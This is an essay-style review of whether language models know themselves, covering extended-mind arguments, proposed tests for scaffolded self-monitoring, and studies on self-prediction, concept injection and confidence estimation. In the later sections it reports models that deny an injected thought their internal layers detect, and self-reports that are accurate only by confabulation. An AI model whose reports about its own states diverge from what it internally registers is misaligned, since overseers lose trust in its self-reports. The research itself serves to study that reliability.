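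The entry "two of my last three date conversions were wrong, use code" fits those conditions badly because it concerns past results, not mental states. An entry such as "my plan is to finish the tax table first" fits better. It also tends to make itself true, since a model that reads and follows it thereby has that plan.

Schwengerer, in *Extending Introspection*, explains a similar effect with beliefs. He imagines asking the original Otto whether he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto looks in his notebook and answers that he does. He is following the rule "If your notebook contains a statement, believe that you believe it." The rule can't mislead him, because he automatically accepts what he reads and so has the belief by the time he reports it. He would be right about his belief even if the museum had moved. This guarantee is less useful for a notes file. A system that reads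 "my date conversions are unreliable" and accepts it will be right that it *takes* its conversions to be unreliable, even if they are perfect. Users want to know whether the conversions are unreliable, and the file is ordinary evidence about that.

Schwengerer also denies that Otto has a real advantage over a bystander. Otto always has the notebook with him, but someone who followed him and read over his shoulder would know as much. Schwengerer calls Otto's advantage accidental privilege. Essential privilege would require evidence that other people could not get even in principle. Encrypting a notes file would give only accidental privilege, because anyone with the password could read it.

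### Calvisius Sabinus and the question of credit

Seneca describes a rich Roman, Calvisius Sabinus, with such a poor memory that he sometimes forgot the name of Ulysses or Achilles. Sabinus bought several slaves at great expense and had them trained to memorise poetry. At dinner parties they stood at the end of his couch, and he asked them for verses, which he often failed to repeat correctly. He still believed that he knew whatever any of his slaves knew.

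In *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, Wheeler starts from the view that knowing something implies deserving credit for believing it truly, and that people earn this credit by using their own cognitive abilities correctly. He thinks Sabinus was right that ownership brings credit, but wrong to think that legally owning his slaves was enough. For Wheeler, the relevant kind of ownership is functional integration, meaning that the resource works together with the rest of someone's cognitive system in the right way. He doesn't say what the right way is, but he allows that the integration may be brief.

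A model that repeats its critic's finding is much like Sabinus repeating a verse. Using the same weights for the model and the critic does not make the finding the model's own, because only text passes between the two calls.

Wheeler's account also bears on what a system knows before it looks anything up. In an experiment by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would delete the statements recalled more of them afterwards than those who believed it would save them. Wheeler asks whether someone who relies on the saved copy knows the facts or only how to find them. She knows the facts if the computer is part of her cognitive system, but only how to find them if it is just a tool. The same question applies to what a model knows about its own errors before it opens its notes file.

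Another case shows how hard it can be to assign credit. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa imagines Otis, a student who skips every organic chemistry class, copies the textbook onto small cards, smuggles them into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor challenges him, Otis argues that the cards meet the same conditions as Otto's notebook, so he knew the chemistry. She fails him because he didn't use the abilities the exam was meant to test, and Aizawa agrees with her. Wheeler thinks the cards were too new to be integrated, but that Otis might win an appeal if they had long been an ordinary part of how he thinks.

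Krist Vaesen gives the example of Sissi, an airport baggage inspector whose new scanner sometimes displays false threats to keep her alert. She spots a real gun that she would probably have missed with the old scanner. Vaesen says she knows the gun is there, but the credit belongs to the scanner or to whoever decided to install it. Wheeler replies that if the scanner is part of an extended Sissi, the extended Sissi earns the credit. If the scanner is only equipment, he says, the case shows at most that people can sometimes know things without earning credit, and he considers the case atypical.

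If a scaffold includes a critic that finds the model's errors, the critic does the work for the model, as the slaves did for Sabinus. A prompt that reminds the model to recheck every date finds no errors itself, but it may get the network to find them, as the scanner did with Sissi. Both scaffolds could raise a self-knowledge score by the same amount, but the network does the monitoring only in the second.

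### Two definitions of introspection

Researchers who study language models have mostly asked the narrower question of when a model's report about itself counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require that the report accurately describe an internal state or mechanism and that a causal process link that state or mechanism to the report.

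Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the causal condition with bare Gemini models, each answering in a single call. They asked one to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The reply included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. They attributed the description to imitation of human writers. In the other example, they asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and then reason about whether its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, was high or low. At 0.5 the model produced a plain statement that elephants are the largest land animals, and at 1.5 it produced something about relentless hordes stampeding for love. It judged the setting correctly both times, though not in every run. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the setting affected the sentence and the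 sentence led to the model's answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, find this condition too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she reads it and says she has a fever, her state caused her report, but she hasn't introspected. People can tell that they are hungry, by contrast, without observing their own behaviour, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out. Song and colleagues therefore also require the process to give information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process may still make mistakes. In their tests, models judged their own sampling temperature no better than other models did.

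The two definitions have different purposes. Comșa and Shanahan want a concept that doesn't assume direct access to one's own mind, since some theories hold that even humans lack it and understand themselves by the same methods they use to understand others. Song and colleagues want to know when a self-report is worth having. If an outside evaluator can find out as much with no more effort, a developer might as well use the evaluator. Their condition seems right for introspection but too strong for self-knowledge in general, because people know their own height even though anyone else can measure it.

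Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could sample several answers to a question without showing them, compare them and report how uncertain it is. They would count this as introspection. The estimator described earlier is close to this case, but there the model itself reports nothing. If the software adds "8 out of 10" to the prompt and the model repeats it, the causal chain is complete, although the case then looks a lot like the thermometer. The estimator fails the stricter definition either way, because anyone with access to the model can ask it ten times and count.

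The condition on computation can also work in a model's favour. Suppose a model's stated confidence in a single call were as reliable as the count from ten samples. An outsider would need roughly ten times as much computation to match it by sampling, so that method would not count against the model. The model would still have to do better than outside methods that take little computation, such as having a different model read the question and answer once.

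**The critic.** Most of a critic's comments describe the draft, not an internal state. The comment "The writer was guessing here" does describe an internal state, and it could meet the causal condition if the guessing affected the text and the text led to the comment. But a critic built on another company's model could make the same comment for the same reason, and that would not be a self-report. Applying Song and colleagues' criterion would require an experiment to test whether a critic with the same weights as the writer does better than one with different weights that uses the same amount of compute.

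A tally of wrong date conversions in the notes file records results, so it is a poor candidate under either definition. An entry such as "I guessed the exchange rate" is a better candidate. It could meet even the stricter definition when the model writes it, if the network had information about the guess that nobody could recover from the transcript with the same effort. Reading the entry an hour later involves no privileged access, because any other model could read the same line.

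### Which thing is the subject

After an hour, it is also unclear whether the reader is the same entity as the writer. Comșa and Shanahan raise this problem about ordinary conversations. One could see the model as a new instance at every turn, with the conversation so far as its input. Any other model could receive the same history and continue as if it had been there from the start. To reduce the problem, they asked for the sentence and the verdict in one reply, which they treat as the work of a single entity.

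There are at least four candidates for the subject of a model's self-knowledge, and each could know different things about itself.

| Candidate | How long it lasts | What it could know about itself |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until a developer retrains them | General tendencies learned in training, but nothing about today's work |
| A running instance | One call | Its present internal state |
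| A conversation | As long as the text continues, even if another model takes over | What happened earlier in the text |
| The scaffolded agent | As long as someone keeps the model, software and files together | Its record across conversations |

In the phrase "my last three date conversions", "my" could refer to a conversation, or to the agent if the conversions took place in different sessions. The phrase makes little sense for the weights, which many programs share, and no sense for an instance that has converted only one date.

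The agent looks like the best owner for a long record, but Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that it is stable enough. They think an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent within and across sessions, and behave and describe itself consistently. Language models make this difficult because they keep no record between calls, choose their words partly at random, can respond very differently to small changes in wording, and deal with the world only through text.

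Perrier and Bennett argue that scaffolding reduces these problems but does not cure them. A memory module only adds text to the network's prompts, leaving the network itself unchanged. Tools let an agent act, but a small change in the prompt can still lead it to misuse them. A planning module depends on the same text, so one contradictory token can disrupt the whole plan. Two agents might also share one network and part of a memory store, making it unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system.

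Some of these doubts seem too strong. Perrier and Bennett accept that a corporation persists because of stable legal practices, and a developer could give an agent something similar, such as a fixed account, a protected file and a log of every change. They would probably reply that the underlying network would be just as unpredictable. That is a good reason not to rely on the agent, but a person can behave erratically and still be the same person.

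Their concern about continuity does matter for self-knowledge. Suppose a developer replaces the network overnight with one that converts dates perfectly, but leaves the notes file unchanged. In the morning, the agent reads in the file, "Two of my last three conversions were wrong." The note is true of the account's history but a bad guide to what the new network will do. Whether the agent still knows something about itself depends on whether "my" refers to the account or to the network.

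### Three tests

No philosophical argument so far settles who owns the monitoring, but several suggest something an experimenter could check. The three tests below were put together for this report and are not an established method.

The removal test involves taking the scaffold away and checking whether the self-knowledge remains. Otis's tutor could have run this test by searching him at the door. Harris's argument also implies the test, because if the network and the combination are different things, someone has to test the network separately. A defender of the extended mind will point out that Otto fails this test too. Failure shows only that the model lacks the knowledge without its scaffold, and the larger system may still have it. The test also can't distinguish Sabinus from Sissi, because both do worse without help.

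In the **substitution test**, researchers give the monitoring job to a different model with the same inputs and see whether accuracy falls. The test comes from the third-party comparison that Song and colleagues require, and from Schwengerer's bystander. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests a related experiment, in which researchers would train a separate model to predict the first model's responses.

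The choice of substitute matters because a weaker model may do worse simply because it is weaker, and a stronger one may do better even if the original has some privileged access. One solution is to have two models judge both their own answers and each other's. The experimenter adds up the models' accuracies on their own answers, then subtracts the total of their accuracies on each other's. Each judge and each set of answers counts once in each total, so overall differences in skill and difficulty cancel out. Any remaining advantage could come from familiarity with a style of writing. Training the substitute on examples of the other model's behaviour would help to rule that out.

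**The return test** is whether the monitor's result reaches the model and changes what it does next. It comes mainly from Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control. Comșa and Shanahan cite a definition by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish in which a system introspects only if it can use information about its current states to control its behaviour. Wheeler's condition of integration implies something similar, since a resource that doesn't affect the rest of the system is hardly integrated with it.

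To pass, the model's behavior must change in response to the information it receives. Suppose the software puts a confidence score in the prompt, and the model takes more care when the score is low. An experimenter can shuffle the scores among the questions. If the model makes as many errors with the shuffled scores as with the original ones, it may be responding to the presence of a score rather than the information in it.

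The table shows what to expect in the three cases.

| Arrangement | Removal | Substitution | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file with a tally of errors | Fails in a new session | Fails: any capable model can read the tally | Passes if the model then uses code |
| Critic with the same weights | Unknown without an experiment | Unknown without an experiment | Passes if the comments improve the next draft |
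| Estimator that shows its score only to the user | Fails if the model's own stated confidence is worse | Fails: any program can count the answers | Fails |

The tests already give different results for the notes file, and they can do so for a critic in more than one way. Suppose a model drafts 100 answers and gets 40 wrong. When it has to answer and check its work in a single call, with room to write out its reasoning, it catches 12 of the 40 errors. A critic with the same weights catches 30 in a second call, and so does a critic built on a different but equally capable model. False alarms are equally common in all three arrangements. When the software sends the model the comments from the critic with the same weights, the model corrects 25 answers.

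In this example, removing the scaffold removes most of the ability to find the errors, and a different model can do the critic's job just as well. The removal and substitution tests therefore both count against the model, but the return test succeeds because the comments lead to 25 corrections. If the different model had caught only 20 errors, the substitution test would have favoured the critic with the same weights, while the removal test would have had the same result. The network might then have some special access to its own errors that it uses only when a second call prompts it to look, which would make it more like Sissi than Sabinus.

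With the original numbers, Song and colleagues would regard the critic as an external evaluator. Wheeler could credit the larger system with all 30 catches if the critic is well enough integrated. On either view, the bare model gets credit for no more than 12.

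## Single-call experiments: what models know about themselves unaided

We can judge what a critic or a notes file adds only if we know how much the model could have reported without it. In nearly all the experiments below, researchers tested a model without scaffolding and did not let it write out its reasoning before answering. The experiments cover how a model would behave and what is happening inside it, the topics on which an observer with only the text is at the greatest disadvantage.

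### Predicting one's own answers

A model asked to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount" might write "Fuji". If it is asked instead for the second character of the continuation it *would* write, the right answer is "u". To answer without first writing the continuation, the network would have to work it out internally and then pick out the letter. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used questions like this to test whether models know things about their own behaviour that an outsider could not learn from examples of it.

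The questions were about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just answer. Other questions were whether the next number in a sequence would be even, or whether the model would pick the option that made more money. A separate call, with randomness set to zero, supplied the true answer.

Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on the same properties, using sets of prompts held out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

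The model could have improved by learning patterns in the examples, as any other model might. To check, the researchers used *cross-prediction*, a form of the substitution test. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, compared the two models, and then swapped their roles.

| Model making the predictions | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
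|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The two models averaged 48.95% accuracy when predicting themselves and 34.2% when predicting each other, an advantage of almost 15 percentage points for self-prediction. GPT-4 also had an advantage, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 points.

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples, so more examples probably would not have helped the outsider. Models trained to predict themselves could also better estimate how often they would give different answers, even though training showed them only their single most likely answer. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should give "a" as the second letter of its answer 70% of the time. On this task, self-prediction training cut the average gap between Llama's predicted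 and actual frequencies from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

The advantage disappeared on harder questions. The models could not beat the simple guessing baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response. Binder and colleagues suspect that a network predicts itself by simulating its answer internally, which could work for one word but probably not for a whole review. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. Training on self-prediction also did not consistently improve results on a broader test of situational awareness.

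Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, since anyone can run the prompt and read the answer. The result is valuable because it isolates something the network can do without that shortcut, even if it first needs training.

### Twins and earlier selves

GPT-4o may predict Llama badly simply because the two models are very different. A person can often guess what an identical twin will order by thinking about what she would order herself, and nobody would call that introspection into the twin. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore looked for an advantage beyond what similarity would explain. (With Harvey Lederman, they later proposed the stricter definition of introspection described earlier.)

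They tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters and no fine-tuning for the task. The test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference within a pair in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in the log probabilities that the network assigned to the two sentences:

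$$\Delta\mathrm{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the other measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model can introspect on its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches the ΔDirect of any other model, even a near copy. Some of the OLMo models were near copies that differed only in the random seed used for training.

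Models that were more alike predicted each other better, but a model predicted itself no better than it predicted a near copy. Even within one model, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25. The models usually judged grammar correctly by either method, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result with Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

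The low correlations matter more than the lack of an advantage over the twins. If a network simulates its own answer, a near copy should be able to simulate it almost as well, so a tie between them would not rule out that the network used its own workings. But here the answers to questions about grammar correlated only weakly with the probabilities. Song and colleagues conclude that the two methods draw on different knowledge, though they accept that a larger or closed model might do better.

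These results conflict less with the cross-prediction results than they seem to, because Binder's models also did poorly before fine-tuning. A clearer conflict comes from *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without fine-tuning or written reasoning. In one task, a model predicted a particular word, up to the tenth, of a reply it had not yet written. In another, a model wrote clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. Across four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the comparison did not include near copies, so similarity could account for much of this advantage, especially in the clue game.

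An earlier version of a model is similar enough to make a good comparison when testing self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

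In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect, mainly in Qwen3-8B. They trained the model to state how its answer would change if someone removed a hint from the question. The training labels described the original model's behaviour, which drifted a little during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanations fitted its new behaviour in 79% of cases. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. If the model had learned only from the labels, its explanations would have fitted the old behaviour, so they must have drawn on something in the current network. Without a penalty that kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

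### Planting a concept

Predictions of behaviour are indirect evidence about what goes on inside a network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested a model more directly by changing its internal state and asking it about the change, a method he calls *concept injection*.

The experimenter first records the network's activations on a prompt that involves some concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracts its activations on a neutral prompt. The difference is a list of numbers, **v**, that stands for the concept. During a later conversation, the experimenter adds this list to the activations **h** at one layer of the network, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

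$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Lindsey tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. When he injected a pattern representing capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The production models he tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

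If the experimenter had only asked what the model was thinking about, a planted "love" pattern might have made it write "I am thinking about love" just because the pattern makes that word more likely. Answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question takes a further step, because the "love" pattern has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey also requires that the state influence the report without passing through the model's earlier output, and Opus 4.1 reported the injection before it had written anything that could give the concept away. An observer with the transcript up to that point would see the same words with or without an injection. This is a much clearer case of privileged access than predicting one's next word, although a researcher who can read the activations could still detect the change.

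Suppose half of all trials include an injection, and a model says "yes" in 20% of those and never in the others. A "yes" is then conclusive, but after a "no" there is still a 44% chance of an injection, so the model would be a poor detector. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that other details in the reports, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be invented.

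In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, without asking about injected thoughts. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model's judgement of whether it had meant to say something depended partly on its earlier internal state, which a critic in a separate call cannot check.

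### Something unusual, but what?

Lindsey counted a success only when the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that noticing and naming are separate achievements, and that only noticing is introspection. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B, with its thinking mode off, and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

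Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whereas one would expect near misses, such as "boat" for "ocean", if it had partial access to the injected concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended towards concrete and pleasant things, whatever the experimenters had injected.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to separate noticing from naming:

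- They had the model's own earlier turn read "Bread." instead of "Ok." when "bread" was the concept to be injected. At best, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by 17.7 points and its rate of detection by 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen detected almost as many injections as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
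- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words and right ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

On their account, the network detects that something is unusual but not what it is. It names the concept only later, after the continuing injection has caused the right word to appear in the text.

Injections can also lead a model to say yes when the right answer is no. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald excluded those layers from their later experiments. Even at one of the better layers, an injection at the highest strength led Qwen to report a feeling of having hands 29% of the time, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected injections in itself more often than it gave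 either of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald still see a real effect at that layer, but the effect is clearly smaller than the raw detection rate suggests.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the network responsible, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. They found components, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no" by default. Components in earlier layers respond to an injected pattern and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different early components, but these act on a common set of gates. Largely separate components in later layers name the concept, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's account.

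A simpler explanation would be that some concept patterns happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". If so, when a pattern triggers detection, its opposite should not. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two patterns, then its opposite. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs.

### Reading and steering activations

Injected concepts are artificial, so one might prefer to test states that arise on their own. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed such a test from neuroscience in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. In *neurofeedback*, for example, a person looks at pictures of spiders while a screen displays a fear score computed from her brain activity, and she learns to lower it.

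For Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the experimenters chose a direction in the network's activations, measured how far each of many sentences moved the activations along it, and converted each measurement into a label of 0 or 1. The prompt gave the model a series of labeled sentences and then a new one to label. The sentences described moral and immoral acts of the kind a person might confess to. One of the directions tested was the one that best separated moral from immoral acts. The others ranged from directions along which the activations varied most to some along which they hardly varied, and most of these had no clear meaning.

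Llama 3.1 8B's labels became more accurate with more examples. They were most accurate for the moral direction, and more accurate for directions that accounted for more of the variation. Their accuracy always fell well short of what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can report only a small part of what its network computes.

Accuracy alone does not show that the model read its own activations. The sentence determines the activations, so a label for the moral direction largely reflects how moral the sentence is, and another model could probably learn to predict it from the same examples. This shortcut is harder with the less meaningful directions, but still possible. A substitution test that gives another model the same examples would help show whether the shortcut explains the accuracy. Concept injection avoids the problem because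 it changes the activations while the text stays the same.

In the other half of the experiment, the model had to write a sentence that would produce a given label. It could do this, again best for the moral direction. This is control, but the model may achieve it by writing about something moral, much as a person can lower her heart rate by sitting down. Lindsey's results are harder to explain this way because he told models to write a fixed sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The pattern for the word was stronger in their activations than when he told them not to think about it, but even with that instruction it was above its usual level.

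### Does the report share a cause with the behaviour?

A model's accurate self-description may be a lucky guess or a memorised line. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for a difference between reports that come from the behaviour's cause and reports that are accurate for some other reason.

Experimenters trained Qwen3-32B, in its non-reasoning mode, to make choices for 100 characters with randomly generated preferences. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and less about its price. The training data included the choices but not the weights behind them. In a separate call, the experimenters asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well, but the correlation between its reported weights and the weights its choices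 implied was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83, although the experimenters had never trained the model to report its weights.

Between those two points, the information about preferences seems to have moved to earlier layers, where the mechanisms for answering questions could perhaps use it. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the smaller Qwen3-14B, which had never learned to report accurately. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

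They then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in the accuracy of their reports. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The two groups' scores overlapped too much to classify any individual model, and some accurate reporters scored low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which describes itself accurately but for the wrong reasons.

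Guo and colleagues found similar evidence by intervening directly. They copied activations from one prompt's run into another's at many points in the network. Where the copy changed the model's answer, it tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. In both studies, some networks use the same machinery to act and to describe the action. Both studies used specially trained models, so they show that such a connection is possible and how one might look for it, more than how common it is.

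### Absent, or only not elicited?

A model that denies having an injected thought may be unable to detect it, or may detect it and still say no. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found the second case in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected concepts into an earlier part of its context, and by default it denied any injection. But when they converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

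They also report that the model could partly tell which of nine concepts they had injected, which seems to contradict the idea that models detect an injection without identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected concept makes its own name more likely whatever the question is, so the right word can become more probable without the model recognising anything.

Training can hide the ability too. Models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse certain requests. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, its rate of detecting and naming rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. But the ability also comes from training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect injections in about 40% of trials, whether or not there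 was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies, and training on good replies alone did not produce it.

Written reasoning may also bring out more self-knowledge. In one check by Atkinson and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's reports about its preferences stayed fairly accurate with reasoning switched on, even at the stage where they were poor without it. Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could partly predict, without written reasoning, how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. That could be self-knowledge, but asking for a prediction might also prompt a more careful answer. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3-32B fits the second explanation, since the request for a prediction spread the network's attention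 more widely over the dilemma.

A failure in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an ability, since a different prompt, more training or more reasoning might have brought it out. Success may not carry over to ordinary work, because detecting a planted concept is very different from noticing a mistake in a date conversion. Models also did worse when the prompt asked only whether they noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, and a model working on a long task would seldom get even that hint.

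This complicates the removal test. The document that raised Qwen's detection rate more than a hundredfold was only text in a prompt, which a scaffold could supply. In the earlier example, the model caught 12 errors on its own and the critic caught 30. Part of that gap may come from the wording of the critic's instructions. To find out how much, a developer would have to give the model the same instructions in a single call.

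## Wrapper experiments: estimating whether an answer is right

An outsider can often judge whether an answer is right without knowing anything about the network that wrote it. So when a scaffold makes a system better at spotting its errors, the improvement is hard to attribute to the model. Most studies below measure success with the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Confidence from one or two calls

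Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them not trained as chat assistants. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read the probability the model assigned to each letter. For the largest model, these probabilities closely matched how often each option was right. But the result depended on the format, and both accuracy and calibration got worse when the last option was replaced with "none of the above".

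For open questions, they had the model write an answer, then asked it in a second call whether that answer was true. P(True) is the probability it assigned to "true". The second call is in effect a critic with the same weights, but it can't write comments or reasoning. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was fairly well calibrated, and answers the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

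Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. A model's mistakes are by their nature ones that it finds plausible, which could explain this result even if models have some special insight into their own work. Kadavath and colleagues add that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from text that someone else put in the prompt.

The model judged its answers better when it could see more of its own attempts. One prompt listed five sampled answers (James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson), then asked whether Monroe was the third US president. These lists helped a lot with short answers and less with long ones, such as computer programs. So in 2022 a simple scaffold was already improving self-evaluation by showing the model its own sampled answers.

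The same researchers also trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the training target. The prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", came from a small extra output added to the network and needed only one pass. Its AUC was 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on supplying the last word of a passage. Training on that task too raised the AUC there to 0.853.

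A P(IK) score might only reflect how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's. This early substitution test suggests that the score depended a little on which model was answering.

Later studies have mostly asked models to state their confidence as a number, and the format also matters here. According to the review by Liu and colleagues, one study found that over 75% of the numbers models gave on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values, and that a scale of 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. The review also reports that models, unlike people, have trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they did on earlier questions. A model may therefore have more information about its likely errors than its stated confidence conveys.

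### Grouping answers by meaning

The estimator described earlier counts how many of ten replies agree, but it needs some way to recognise agreement. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring how much the meaning of the answers varies. Their method has three steps:

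1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question. Another model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread among them.

If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the *semantic entropy* is

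$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose someone asks which protein a certain drug acts on. Six of the ten answers name one protein, three name another and one names a third. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by this maximum, which gives 0.39 here, so that scores from different numbers of samples are comparable. Entropy also distinguishes cases that counting the answers that agree would treat alike. If the other four answers had named four different proteins, six out of ten would still agree, but the entropy would be 1.23.

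This is the discrete version of the method, which needs only the text of the answers. The main version weights each answer by the probability the network assigned it, and the two perform about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. The models answered in one short sentence, with no written reasoning. The table gives the average over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

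| Method | What it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own judgement, with the sampled answers and up to 20 marked examples in its prompt | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | Probabilities of the sampled answers, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | The network's final activations, read by a classifier trained on right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

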